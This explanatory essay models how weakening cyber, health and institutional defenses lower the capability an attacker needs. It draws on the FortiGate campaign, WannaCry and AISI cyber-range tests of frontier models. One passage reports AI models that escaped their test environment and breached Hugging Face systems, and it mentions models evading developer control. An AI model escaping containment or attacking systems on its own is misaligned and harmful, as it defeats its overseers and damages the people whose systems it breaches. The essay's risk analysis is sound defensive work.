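# Catastrophic AI Risk When Defenses Weaken

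## What does it mean for the defender to set the threshold?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems, or people using them, will cause harm on a very large scale, for instance through cyberattacks, biological weapons or a loss of human control over the systems. How capable an attacker must be to cause such harm depends on who is defending and how well, and defenses can change while the AI stays the same. Discussions of catastrophic risk usually start from what the AI systems can do.

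*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes an everyday case from hacking. In January and February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to middling technical skill used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which guard the edge of company networks, in over 55 countries. The attacker got in through management pages that owners had left open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login check. Against patched services and closed ports, the same attacker mostly failed and moved on to softer targets. The evidence is unusually direct because the attacker left working notes, including records of failures, on a publicly accessible server. The attacker and the AI tools were the same throughout, so the results differed because some victims had maintained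 their defenses better than others.

### Required capability and two kinds of threshold

A *defender* is anyone whose work prevents, detects, contains or repairs harm, such as a company's security team, a health agency or a court. *Defensive capacity* is what defenders can do at a given time, which depends on their staff, skill, equipment, authority and speed. A security team with excellent software has very little defensive capacity at night if nobody is on duty.

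*Required capability* is the least capability that gives an attacker a stated chance of success against a given defense. In symbols, with $c$ for the attacker's capability, $D$ for defensive capacity and $p$ for the stated chance:

$$R(D, p) = \min\{\,c : P(\text{success} \mid c, D) \ge p\,\}$$

The chance $p$ strongly affects how much skill an attacker needs. An attacker who scans thousands of networks can accept a 1% success rate, since a thousand attempts would still yield about ten break-ins. An attacker who must get into a particular power station on the first try needs far more skill. But for any fixed $p$, $R$ falls as $D$ falls, and in this sense the defender sets the threshold.

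AI policy already uses the word "threshold" in two other ways. A *capability threshold* is a model ability that triggers extra safeguards under a developer's safety policy. A *risk threshold* is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of risk thresholds from older industries. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it is above one in 10,000 per plant-year.

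Koessler and colleagues propose that a company or regulator set capability thresholds by first deciding how much risk is tolerable, then building a risk model (a map of the routes from risk factors to harm) to identify the model capabilities at which risk would exceed that limit. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds in practice, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions.

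If the risk model includes the defender, the capability threshold depends on how strong the defense is. Suppose a government will accept at most a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that some attack succeeds. While the defense is well staffed, only an AI model at level 8 on an imaginary capability scale would push the chance past that limit. After a round of cuts, a model at level 5 would. A developer who wrote "level 8" into a policy before the cuts is now using the wrong threshold, even though the government's tolerance for risk hasn't changed.

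### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

A formula from national security work puts attacker and defender side by side. The version in the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think tank's report from May of that year, reads:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Threat} \times \text{Vulnerability} \times \text{Consequence}$$

Threat means the actors who might do harm, along with their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let a threat through, in institutions as well as in machines. Consequence means the resulting harm, which depends partly on how far it spreads and how people respond. According to the Federation of American Scientists, AI can raise all three at once by strengthening attackers, adding weaknesses as it makes systems more complex and opaque, and worsening the harm by leaving less time to respond. A defender can lower the risk by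 reducing vulnerability and consequence, even if the threat remains.

The federation illustrates this with polio. The disease once spread widely, the population was susceptible, and the health effects were severe. Vaccination campaigns sharply reduced vulnerability and also what the federation calls effective threat, presumably because a virus that meets few susceptible people circulates less. Risk fell dramatically although the virus survived. By the same reasoning, if vaccination lapses, the risk returns even if the virus hasn't changed. Taken at face value, the multiplication means that tripling vulnerability raises risk as much as tripling threat.

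The federation calls the formula a heuristic, "and not a literal equation", because the terms affect one another. As a small example, the FortiGate attacker settled on the targets with the weakest defenses.

Other recent work reaches the same starting point without the multiplication. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and argue that risk modeling has to go beyond isolated measures of model capability, to how harm arises in the social and technical systems around a model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the relationship as a difference, which it names the capability-control gap:

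$$G(t) = C_{AI}(t) - C_{control}(t)$$

Here $C_{AI}$ stands for the consequential things AI can do in a particular deployment, and $C_{control}$ for the combined ability of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt it. The gap can widen because AI improves or because control shrinks. Nobody has calibrated a common scale for the two quantities, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges, so the equation is only conceptual notation. It can sometimes show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, but not how large it is. The control term also covers only prevention, so it leaves out the defender's work after harm has happened.

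### How defenses weaken

"Weaker defenses" can mean several things, and each calls for its own evidence and its own remedy.

*Absolute decline* is a fall in defensive capacity itself, for example through lost staff or unmaintained systems. England's National Health Service (NHS) suffered from it in May 2017, when WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment, infected its computers. The *Investigation* published that October by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that the infected organizations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Central government had written to hospital trusts in 2014 about moving off Windows XP by April 2015, and the health service's digital agency had issued critical alerts in the two months before the attack. However, the Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether anybody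 had complied. The head of the National Audit Office called the attack "relatively unsophisticated" and said that basic security practice could have prevented it. Upkeep remedies this form of weakening, and an auditor can find it by looking at the defender alone, counting the unpatched machines or vacant posts and comparing the totals with last year's.

A defense can also undergo *relative decline*, in which its capacity holds steady or grows, but more slowly than the threats it faces. The Federation of American Scientists describes ransomware, which includes WannaCry, in roughly these terms. Attack tools and markets for them have become more widely accessible, while many critical systems remain insufficiently hardened. A hospital could not find this problem in its own records, which might even show more security staff and faster patching every year. It would have to compare its defenses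 with what attackers can now do. More upkeep of the same kind won't be enough, so the remedy is either to improve defenses faster or to slow the spread of the attackers' tools.

*Overload* leaves the defender's capacity intact but gives it more work than it can handle. AI makes overload easier to cause because software can act around the clock and in many places at once. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an AI-driven intruder had left a log of more than 17,000 events. At two minutes per event, one analyst would have needed about 14 working weeks to read it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used AI agents to analyze the log instead, so it avoided overload. Without such tools, a defender with its full team intact would still not have learned in time what the intruder had done. The signs of overload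 are queues, backlogs and unread alerts, and the remedies are automation, triage and staff who can be called in at short notice.

It helps to specify which part of a defense has weakened. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* that tests of a model's capabilities have limited power to predict risk. They sort the relevant indicators for a country into vulnerability (background conditions that predispose it to harm), coping capacity (what it can do right after a shock) and adaptive capacity (policies that reshape the situation over the longer term). WannaCry exposed weak coping capacity as well as vulnerability. The Department of Health had a response plan but had never tested it locally, it was not immediately clear who should lead, and many organizations could not email national bodies because the attack had infected their systems or they had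 shut those systems down as a precaution.

Gandhi and colleagues applied their framework to Australia but found it hard to say whether the country's resilience was adequate, because they had no defined ideal and no comparable scores for other countries. A decline should be easier to establish than adequacy, since that only requires measuring the same indicator on two dates. Their framework has only one reading so far, and they leave data over time to future work.

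### People using AI, and AI acting on its own

The FortiGate attacker was a person using AI tools. The usual measure of AI's contribution in such cases is *uplift*, the increase in an actor's chance of success, or in the harm done, from using AI. If an amateur has a 2% chance of some result without AI and 10% with it, the uplift is eight percentage points. Uplift depends on the target as much as on the model. Both chances may be near zero against a very strong defense and near 100% against a very weak one, leaving little uplift in either case.

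An AI system can also attack without anyone directing it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that the intruders at Hugging Face were models that OpenAI was testing internally and that had escaped their test environment. By August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed autonomous hacks, according to ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026). Before these events, the State of California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, had already distinguished between a model helping people do harm and a model acting on its own. It lists expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons separately from cyberattacks and crimes that a model commits with no meaningful human oversight. It also lists a model's evading the control of its developer or user as a separate risk.

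Police can deter or arrest a human attacker, and an AI company can close the attacker's account. These measures don't work in the same way against an AI system acting by itself. The first line of defense against such a system is the developer's own containment, and the last may be an institution with the authority and means to shut it down. Threat and vulnerability, which are separate terms in the risk formula, also overlap in this case. In the formula, a vulnerability lets an existing threat through, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that poor oversight of a capable AI system can create the threat.

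### When a breach is not a catastrophe

Definitions of catastrophe differ enormously. California law sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the term for events on the scale of several million deaths, or severe disruption to the global social and political order. Even three million deaths would be 60,000 times California's casualty figure. It is sensible to treat California's threshold as the minimum for a catastrophe, and to state whether anything above it comes near the higher threshold. The property-damage criterion is the weaker part of that minimum, because a fast-moving computer worm might do a billion dollars of damage without injuring anyone.

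Most breaches of weak targets fall far short of either line. The National Audit Office reports that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 81 of 236 hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 or more cancelled appointments. Hospitals in five areas had to send emergency patients elsewhere. Four days later only two hospitals were still doing so, and most of the infected acute trusts kept treating urgent cases throughout. This was a serious failure of a public service, with real consequences for patients, but it was over fairly quickly.

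A break-in becomes a catastrophe only if the intruder reaches something on which lives depend, the damage is very large in one place or spreads to many, and it happens faster than people can repair it. Few attackers want this. The one behind the FortiGate campaign probably wanted money, not mass death. The Hugging Face intrusion reached a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials before the company contained it.

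Still, WannaCry's modest toll was partly due to luck. On the first evening, an independent security researcher found and activated a "kill switch" that stopped the program from locking more devices. The attack also fell on a Friday, just before most family doctors' practices closed for the weekend. Attacks can also spread further than their authors intend. NotPetya, another self-spreading program of the same period, caused widespread disruption far beyond its original target.

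### When does decline decide?

To cause a catastrophe, an attacker therefore needs enough capability to complete the whole chain, from entry through to harm that nobody repairs in time. Weakness anywhere along that chain can lower the capability required, and the attacker's own capability can rise to meet it. The central question is when declining defenses, rather than new capability, determine whether a catastrophe is possible.

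A hypothetical scale shows how to tell whether weaker defenses or new AI capability made a catastrophe possible. Suppose the catastrophe once required a capability of 70, but after years of neglected defenses it requires only 40. An attacker who has been at 50 all along can now cause it only because the defenses declined. An attacker who rose from 30 to 80 can cause it because of the new capability, which would have been enough against the old defenses too. An attacker who rose from 30 to 50 needed both changes, so either restoring the defenses or holding back the AI would have prevented the catastrophe.

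Relative decline fits this test badly. If the requirement stays at 70 while an attacker goes from 60 to 75, "the attacker improved" and "the defender failed to keep up" describe the same event, and choosing between them depends on how much the defender could fairly have been expected to improve. Overload is hard to classify for a different reason. A flood of AI-generated attacks can lower the capability that each attack requires, even if nobody's budget is cut. The new capability then causes harm by weakening the defense.

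## How does a weaker defense reduce the capability an attacker needs?

How far a decline in defense lowers required capability depends on how attack and defense combine to produce an outcome. Economists who study wars, lawsuits and lobbying have a standard tool for this, the *contest success function*, which turns the efforts of two rivals into a chance of winning for each. In the most common of the versions surveyed by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012), in *Contest Functions*, only the ratio of the two efforts matters. With $A$ for the strength of the attack and $D$ for the strength of the defense, the attacker's chance of success is:

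$$p = \frac{A^m}{A^m + D^m}$$

The exponent $m$ measures how decisive an advantage is. When $m$ is close to zero the contest is nearly a lottery, and as $m$ grows toward infinity the stronger side always wins. Solving for $A$ gives the required capability:

$$R(D, p) = D\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/m}$$

If $m = 2$ and an attacker wants a 10% chance of success, the odds are 1 to 9. The square root of one ninth is one third, so the attacker needs a capability of $D/3$. If the defense falls from 100 to 60, the required capability falls from about 33 to 20.

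Both numbers fell by 40% because $R$ is proportional to $D$, and the same would be true for any $m$ and any target. The exponent $m$ does affect how much an existing attacker gains. The table shows this for an attacker who had exactly a 10% chance before the decline.

| $m$ | Required capability at $D = 100$ | Required capability at $D = 60$ | The old attacker's chance at $D = 60$ |
|---|---|---|---|
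| 1 | 11 | 7 | 16% |
| 2 | 33 | 20 | 24% |
| 4 | 58 | 35 | 46% |

When the stronger side usually wins, a decline in defense moves a weak attacker from a small chance of success to nearly even odds. The same decline adds little when luck plays a large part, because weak attackers already had some chance.

The proportional result comes from the choice of function. Jia and colleagues also describe a version in which the attacker's chance of success depends on the difference between the attacker's and defender's efforts. We can adjust that version so that an attacker again needs 33 for a 10% chance against a defense of 100. Once the defense falls to 60, however, an attacker with no capability would have a 12% chance. That is hard to believe of most serious attacks, which is a reason to prefer the ratio version here. The gap between the two versions' results is also a reason not to treat 33 and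 20 as measurements.

### Converting the decline into months

A fall in required capability can also be expressed as the time attackers would otherwise have waited for AI to improve by the same factor. Going from 20 to 33.3 takes $\log_2(33.3/20) = 0.74$ doublings. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete has doubled every 8 months or, in a later estimate, every 4.7 months. The decline in defense therefore equals about 6 months of AI progress at the slower rate and about 3.5 months at the faster one.

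This uses a trend in task length only as an illustration. A model that can finish tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily have twice the $A$, and AISI cautions that its results don't show how models would perform against defended real-world systems.

The conversion also allows a comparison between defensive decline and growth in the attacker's capability. Suppose the 40% loss had built up gradually over five years. With an 8-month doubling time, capability would have doubled 7.5 times over the same period, so the decline would account for only about 9% of the combined shift in the attacker's favor. A defender whose defenses stayed constant would lose as much ground every six months. By this arithmetic, absolute decline matters most when it is sudden, or when something else holds the attacker's capability down, such as restricted access to the best models. Over longer periods, relative decline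 accounts for most of the shift.

### Layers that fail together

Most important systems have several layers of defense. Suppose an attack has to get past an email filter, a login check, barriers inside the network and a monitoring team. If each independently stops 80% of the attempts that reach it, then $0.2^4$, or 0.16%, get through all four. If each stops only 60%, then $0.4^4$, or 2.56%, get through. That is sixteen times as many, because each layer lets through twice the share of attempts it did before and the four doublings multiply. An attacker who once needed about 625 attempts per success would now need about 39. Someone who inspected only one layer would see a moderate decline and could easily miss the combined effect.

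This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. *Common-cause failure*, in which several layers fail at once for the same reason, can make extra layers nearly useless. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case the last nine techniques add no protection.

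In *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives poor maintenance as an example of a factor that can make backups fail even though it is not a property of any one component. When one of several backup machines fails, operators often test the others and argue that the failure was isolated. The NRC does not accept a successful test as proof, because the organizational fault that caused the first failure may still be there.

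One way to estimate the effect is the β-factor model, which Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat describe as the de facto standard. It attributes a share β of each layer's failures to causes that disable every layer together. With β at 10%, the four layers that each stop 80% of attempts let through about 2.1%, nearly all of it because of shared failures. If each layer stops only 60%, about 5.6% get through. But the event that weakens the layers may also make them more likely to fail together. If budget cuts leave one exhausted team running all four, β might rise to 50%, and about 20% of attempts would then succeed.

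Some attackers look for such shared causes. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It reports that ransomware groups in 2025 targeted backups, the services that manage user accounts, and the software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine. An attacker can disable all the virtual computers at once by encrypting the storage they share. Among other measures, Kutscher recommends separating backups from the company's main account directory, which makes an existing layer of defense independent again.

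AI can also give several layers of defense a shared cause of failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that generative models write, defend and test. If the same kind of model does all three jobs, a flaw it is prone to miss can get into the code and pass both review and testing. Different models' errors also tend to become more correlated as the models become more capable. So a security department that replaces departing staff with copies of one model might maintain or even improve every layer, yet lose much of the benefit of having several.

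### Two sharp thresholds

In the contest function, weakening the defense slightly also slightly reduces the capability an attacker needs. Some defenses instead fail abruptly, because work piles up faster than anyone can clear it or because each harm causes further harm.

One example is the race to patch software before attackers exploit its flaws. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats open vulnerabilities as a queue, and each leaves the queue when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. In an illustrative calculation, 100 vulnerabilities arrived per unit of time. In that time, a defender able to patch 200 suffered 0.29 breaches, one able to patch 100 suffered 6.79, and one able to patch only 10 suffered 84.16. The first defender's extra capacity, which seemed idle, prevented most of the breaches that the second defender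 suffered.

The length of the queue is a poor warning sign once capacity is well below the arrival rate. Yun and colleagues found that further cuts to capacity hardly lengthened the queue, because attackers were removing vulnerabilities from it by exploiting them. A manager watching only the queue's length might conclude that the situation had stabilized.

Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, add attackers who attract other attackers, for instance when word of a working exploit spreads. While a flaw stays open, the expected number of attackers working on it changes at a net rate $\kappa$. The defender discovers flaws at rate $\delta$ and patches them at rate $\mu$, while new flaws appear at rate $\gamma$. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if

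$$\delta > \kappa \quad \text{and} \quad \mu - \gamma > \kappa$$

The difference $\mu - \gamma$ is the spare patching capacity, which is what remains after keeping up with newly arriving flaws. In the baseline example of Cosandal and colleagues, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25, and spare patching capacity is 0.20 (a patching rate of 1.0 minus an arrival rate of 0.8). The average flaw is exploited 34 times. If we lower the patching rate in their formula and leave the attackers unchanged, a 3% cut raises the average to about 83 exploits, and a 5% cut leaves no finite average.

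The average can be infinite without every flaw being attacked endlessly, because a few flaws stay open so long and attract so many attackers that they raise it without limit. Real attackers are finite in number and eventually lose interest. Cosandal and colleagues also analyze a version of the model in which interest fades, and there the average stays finite. The precise threshold therefore depends on attackers continuing to attract one another, so the steep rise in the average just before it is the more practical warning.

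Giving both sides better tools may not help the defender. When Cosandal and colleagues doubled the attackers' rates of arrival and attraction and the defender's rates of discovery and patching, the average went from 34 to infinity. Spare patching capacity rose sixfold, to 1.20, but discovery became the bottleneck because it only doubled, to 0.50, while net attacker growth rose from 0.15 to 0.55. In the simpler queue of Yun and colleagues, speeding up everything fourfold left the typical backlog unchanged but quadrupled the rate of breaches per unit of time, from 2.06 to 8.24. When only the attack side and the arrival of new flaws sped up, the rate reached 13.23.

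Both models assume that defenders can patch a vulnerability before attackers exploit it, but often no patch exists when the attacks begin. Kutscher estimates that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the software's maker released a patch. Until the patch is released, the defender depends entirely on other layers of defense.

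Epidemics have a similar threshold. The *reproduction number* is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Suppose it is 3 without a public health response. A response that cuts transmission by 70% lowers it to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks, while one that cuts transmission by only 60% lowers it to 1.2 and the outbreak grows. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases would have about 35 cases in the tenth generation of infections under the stronger response and about 619 under the weaker one.

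The same calculation gives the reproduction number a pathogen needs to keep spreading. That threshold is 3.3 when the response cuts transmission by 70%, but only 2.5 when it cuts transmission by 60%. A pathogen with a reproduction number of 3 that would once have died out can now cause an epidemic without being any more contagious. This calculation ignores immunity, which would slow the growth as people recovered, and treats the response as constant. In practice, a growing outbreak can overload contact tracers and hospitals, so the 60% reduction may start to shrink.

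### Weakest links and best defenders

The analysis so far assumes one defender. When there are many, the capability an attacker needs depends on whether the weakest or the strongest defender determines the outcome.

In a *weakest-link problem*, an attacker who gets past the worst-defended member harms everyone. A company whose suppliers can all log in to its network has this problem. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications along part of France's eastern border. The line did not extend along the border with Belgium, and the German plan in 1940 took advantage of the gap.

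In a *best-defender problem*, the reverse of a weakest-link problem, one defender's success protects everybody. When a single researcher activated WannaCry's kill switch, that helped people who had done nothing to protect themselves. Finding software flaws can work the same way. Garfinkel and Dafoe count everyone with an interest in patching as one collective defender, because a flaw that any of them finds and reports is no longer secret. But defenders still have to install the patch, and on a shared network that may turn the problem back into a weakest-link one.

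Suppose there are ten defenders, each with a strength of 100, and one falls to 60. The average only drops to 96, but in a weakest-link problem, using the contest function with $m = 2$, the required capability drops from 33 to 20. In a best-defender problem it stays at 33, even if nine of the ten decline. A national average of security spending or hospital preparedness could therefore fall when the risk hasn't changed, or stay high when one neglected organization has exposed all the rest.

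### When attack and defense grow together

Security scholars call the relative ease of attacking and defending the *offense-defense balance*. Garfinkel and Dafoe measure it with a "ratio-for-success", the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that would give the attacker a chosen degree of success. The denominator is the required capability, although they let it represent money or effort as well as ability. In the contest function with $m = 2$ and a 10% target, the ratio is always 3, so doubling both sides' investments doesn't change the attacker's chance of success, but they argue that in many real conflicts it would.

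Their model of *zero-days*, software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them, is simple enough to work through. A system has $N$ flaws, attacker and defender search at random, and one unit of effort finds one flaw. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of zero-days is

$$S = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

If a piece of software has ten flaws and an attacker and a defender each spend one unit of effort looking for them, the attacker gets an average of 0.9 zero-days, which are flaws the defender hasn't found. That rises to 2.5 at five units each, then falls to 0.9 at nine and zero at ten. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, which benefits the attacker. Eventually the defender finds nearly all of them, leaving the attacker little or nothing to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive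 scaling, and they predict it for ground invasions too, where a large enough army can cover a whole front.

In this model, an attacker needs $N/(N-D)$ units of effort to expect one zero-day. Against a defender who has found nine of the ten flaws, that is 10 units. If the defender's effort falls by 40%, to 5.4 units, the attacker needs only about 2.2, a drop of 78%. If the defender had found only five flaws, the same 40% fall would lower the requirement from 2 units to about 1.4, a drop of 29%. Under the contest function, both requirements would have fallen by 40%. A cut therefore helps the attacker most when the defender had found nearly every flaw, because that defense worked by leaving almost no gaps.

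Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new flaws appear during the search. If developers add flaws faster than defenders can find them, defenders may never reach the stage at which further growth helps them. However, automated tools might lead attackers and defenders to the same flaws, which would favor the defense because a flaw that both have found is no longer a zero-day. This kind of correlation improves security, unlike correlation between defensive layers, which weakens it.

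The pattern has exceptions. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth on both sides to keep favoring the attacker when missiles are fired at a ship, because the ship probably cannot fill the sky with interceptors without them getting in one another's way. They are unsure about drone swarms and leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

Scholars disagree about which side AI will favor. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) found that scholars lean toward the view that offense has the advantage in cyber conflict, but have not reached a consensus. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, argues that the defense has more to gain from AI automation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the answer depends partly on choices about who gets access to models, what research receives funding and which standards apply. A hospital or power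 company may hesitate to adopt an AI security tool because there is no standard way to check its quality, while an attacker can simply try the tool and see whether it works. Defenses would then decline relative to attacks even though no one's technology had gotten worse.

### Skill as defensive capacity

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that the balance should be defined by the benefits and costs of a particular operation to each side, rather than treated as a property of technology. Those costs depend heavily on organizational skill. A complex computer system contains many flaws, and an attacker will probably find one before the defender has found them all. But the defender has full access to the system, can check software for common errors before using it, and can keep scanning and updating. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, an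 International Security policy brief based on the article, attributes attackers' apparent advantage mainly to "the offense's relatively simple goals and the defense's poor management".

Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. Slayton estimates that it probably cost the attackers more than the defenders and delayed the Iranian program by less than three months. Valeriano, reviewing the article for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, called Stuxnet a likely outlier and rejected the framework of offense and defense. That is a fair objection to generalizing about cost from one unusual operation. But Valeriano agreed that the skill of security professionals is what matters. Nine years later, Kutscher still traces the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures.

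If Slayton is right, $D$ can fall while the budget stays the same. A department might become weaker despite buying better software if its most experienced people leave the same year. AI could change this, because skilled labor dominated both sides' costs in the Stuxnet case and AI tools now supply some of that labor. An attacker can rent the skill immediately, but a badly managed defender with the same tools still has to decide who may act on what the tools find, and may leave the findings unread.

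### When a weak defense is not enough

Some harms require great capability even when nobody is defending against them. Stuxnet's developers had to know how Iran's centrifuges worked, including the methods and settings for controlling their pressure. Engineers often pass on such knowledge in person without writing it down, so removing every password from the plant would not have supplied it. Gathering it took costly and risky espionage by people on the ground.

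The contest function can represent this with one more term. Jia and colleagues include a version for contests that may end in a draw, with a constant $s$ in the denominator:

$$p = \frac{A^m}{s + A^m + D^m}$$

Here $s$ can stand for the difficulty of the task itself. Suppose $m = 2$ and $s = 22{,}500$, which makes the task as hard as overcoming an extra defense of 150. For a 10% chance of success, the attacker needs a capability of 60 when the defense is at 100 and 54 when it has fallen to 60. The 40% decline in defense therefore reduces the required capability by only 10%, compared with 40% in the earlier case. Even with no defense, the attacker still needs 50. For harms of this kind, growth in AI capability matters more than decline in defense, particularly if AI can replace the expert knowledge that made the task hard.

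Weak defense is also harmless if nobody attacks. Suppose a serious attempt on some target comes once every 50 years on average. If a decline in defense raises the attacker's chance of success from 10% to 24%, the yearly risk of a successful attack rises from 0.2% to about 0.5%. The risk more than doubles but remains small because attempts are rare. However, attempts may also become more frequent, because a target that becomes easy can attract people who would never have tried a hard one.

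Even frequent break-ins do not cause a catastrophe if the intruder cannot reach any vital systems, as in a village library whose computers are not connected to a hospital or power station.

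## What happens when modestly capable AI meets weak cyber defenses?

In the FortiGate campaign, one attacker used the same AI tools against a great many targets, with both strong and weak defenses, in a little over five weeks. This makes the campaign a useful case for studying how defenses affect the outcome of an attack. Researchers have since made a similar comparison deliberately, by running AI attackers against simulated networks with different levels of protection.

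### One attacker, many defenses

The attacker used software to scan the internet for exposed FortiGate management pages and try commonly reused passwords on them. AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the devices themselves.

AI helped at every stage. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, one to write tools and plan attacks and another for advice when progress stalled inside a particular network. The attacker once gave a service the complete internal layout of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to get further in. The AI-written tools were crude and failed on unusual inputs, but there were as many of them as AWS would normally expect from a well-resourced development team. At several organizations the attacker copied every stored login credential and targeted the backup servers, a common step before a ransomware attack.

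The AI's plans were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from the plan, and could neither fix a failed attack nor come up with another. In notes on one victim, the attacker described the victim's main systems as "well-protected". AWS concluded that the attacker's advantage lay in efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill.

This comes close to a *natural experiment*, in which events, not a researcher, vary one factor while the others stay much the same. But nobody assigned the defenses at random. An organization that requires a second login check probably also has more staff and newer equipment, so the campaign doesn't show which measure stopped the attacker. It also doesn't provide a success rate, because AWS counts the devices the attacker entered but not all the devices the attacker tried. Six hundred successes would be 10% of 6,000 attempts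 but 0.1% of 600,000.

The campaign is weaker evidence about how much AI helped the attacker. There was no similar attacker working without AI to compare with, and criminals were guessing passwords long before AI could help them. AWS judges that a campaign of this scale would once have required a much larger and more skilled team. Its estimate is informed by a good view of the attack, but AWS also sells some of the security services it recommends in its account of the campaign.

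It's also unclear how well the hardened targets would have done if there had been no easier victims for the attacker to move on to. If every owner had closed the exposed pages, some attackers might have persisted or paid for better tools.

An exercise by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives a more controlled comparison of defenders. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how CISA's red team, staff who act as attackers, used the same methods at the same time against a government services body and a water and wastewater operator. One organization's security team caught the first malicious program and took affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones and nobody responded. The red team eventually read the security team's email there to check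 whether anyone had noticed.

The second organization was overloaded, but the red team took over the entire Windows network and reached the most sensitive systems at both organizations. Quick detection did not make up for weaknesses in how the networks were set up. CISA's exercise compared two human teams, so it supports a point about defenders but is not direct evidence about AI.

### AI against undefended networks

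A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network on which people test attacks and defenses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted access to, became the first model to finish. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

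AISI reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. These samples are small. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap between them at least this large about 37% of the time. The newer version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on industrial control equipment, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had become stuck in the industrial range's office network, before its knowledge of industrial equipment mattered much.

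Both ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems where the attacker already has network access. It could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

The missing penalty matters more than it may seem. Suppose an AI attacker succeeds in 30% of its attempts, as Mythos Preview did in April. If nobody is watching and the attempts are independent, ten of them give a 97% chance of at least one success. Now suppose that after each failure there is a chance $q$ that a defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of ever succeeding, with unlimited attempts, is

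$$P = \frac{0.3}{1 - 0.7(1-q)}$$

With $q$ at 50%, the attacker succeeds 46% of the time. With $q$ at 90%, the attacker succeeds 32% of the time, hardly more often than with a single attempt. Even if a security team never stops a first attempt, it can still remove most of the benefit of repeated attempts, and the ability to keep trying is one of the main things AI gives an unskilled attacker.

Attackers can also get better results by letting a model work for longer. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, compared seven models released over eighteen months. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the computing power spent on each run, so each doubling of computing power produced about the same additional progress. The paper found no point at which this pattern stopped.

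### How modest is the capability?

Mythos Preview was among the strongest models in the world when AISI tested it, so the results show what a leading model could do to a weak network, not what a modest one could. But capabilities that only the leading companies have soon become common.

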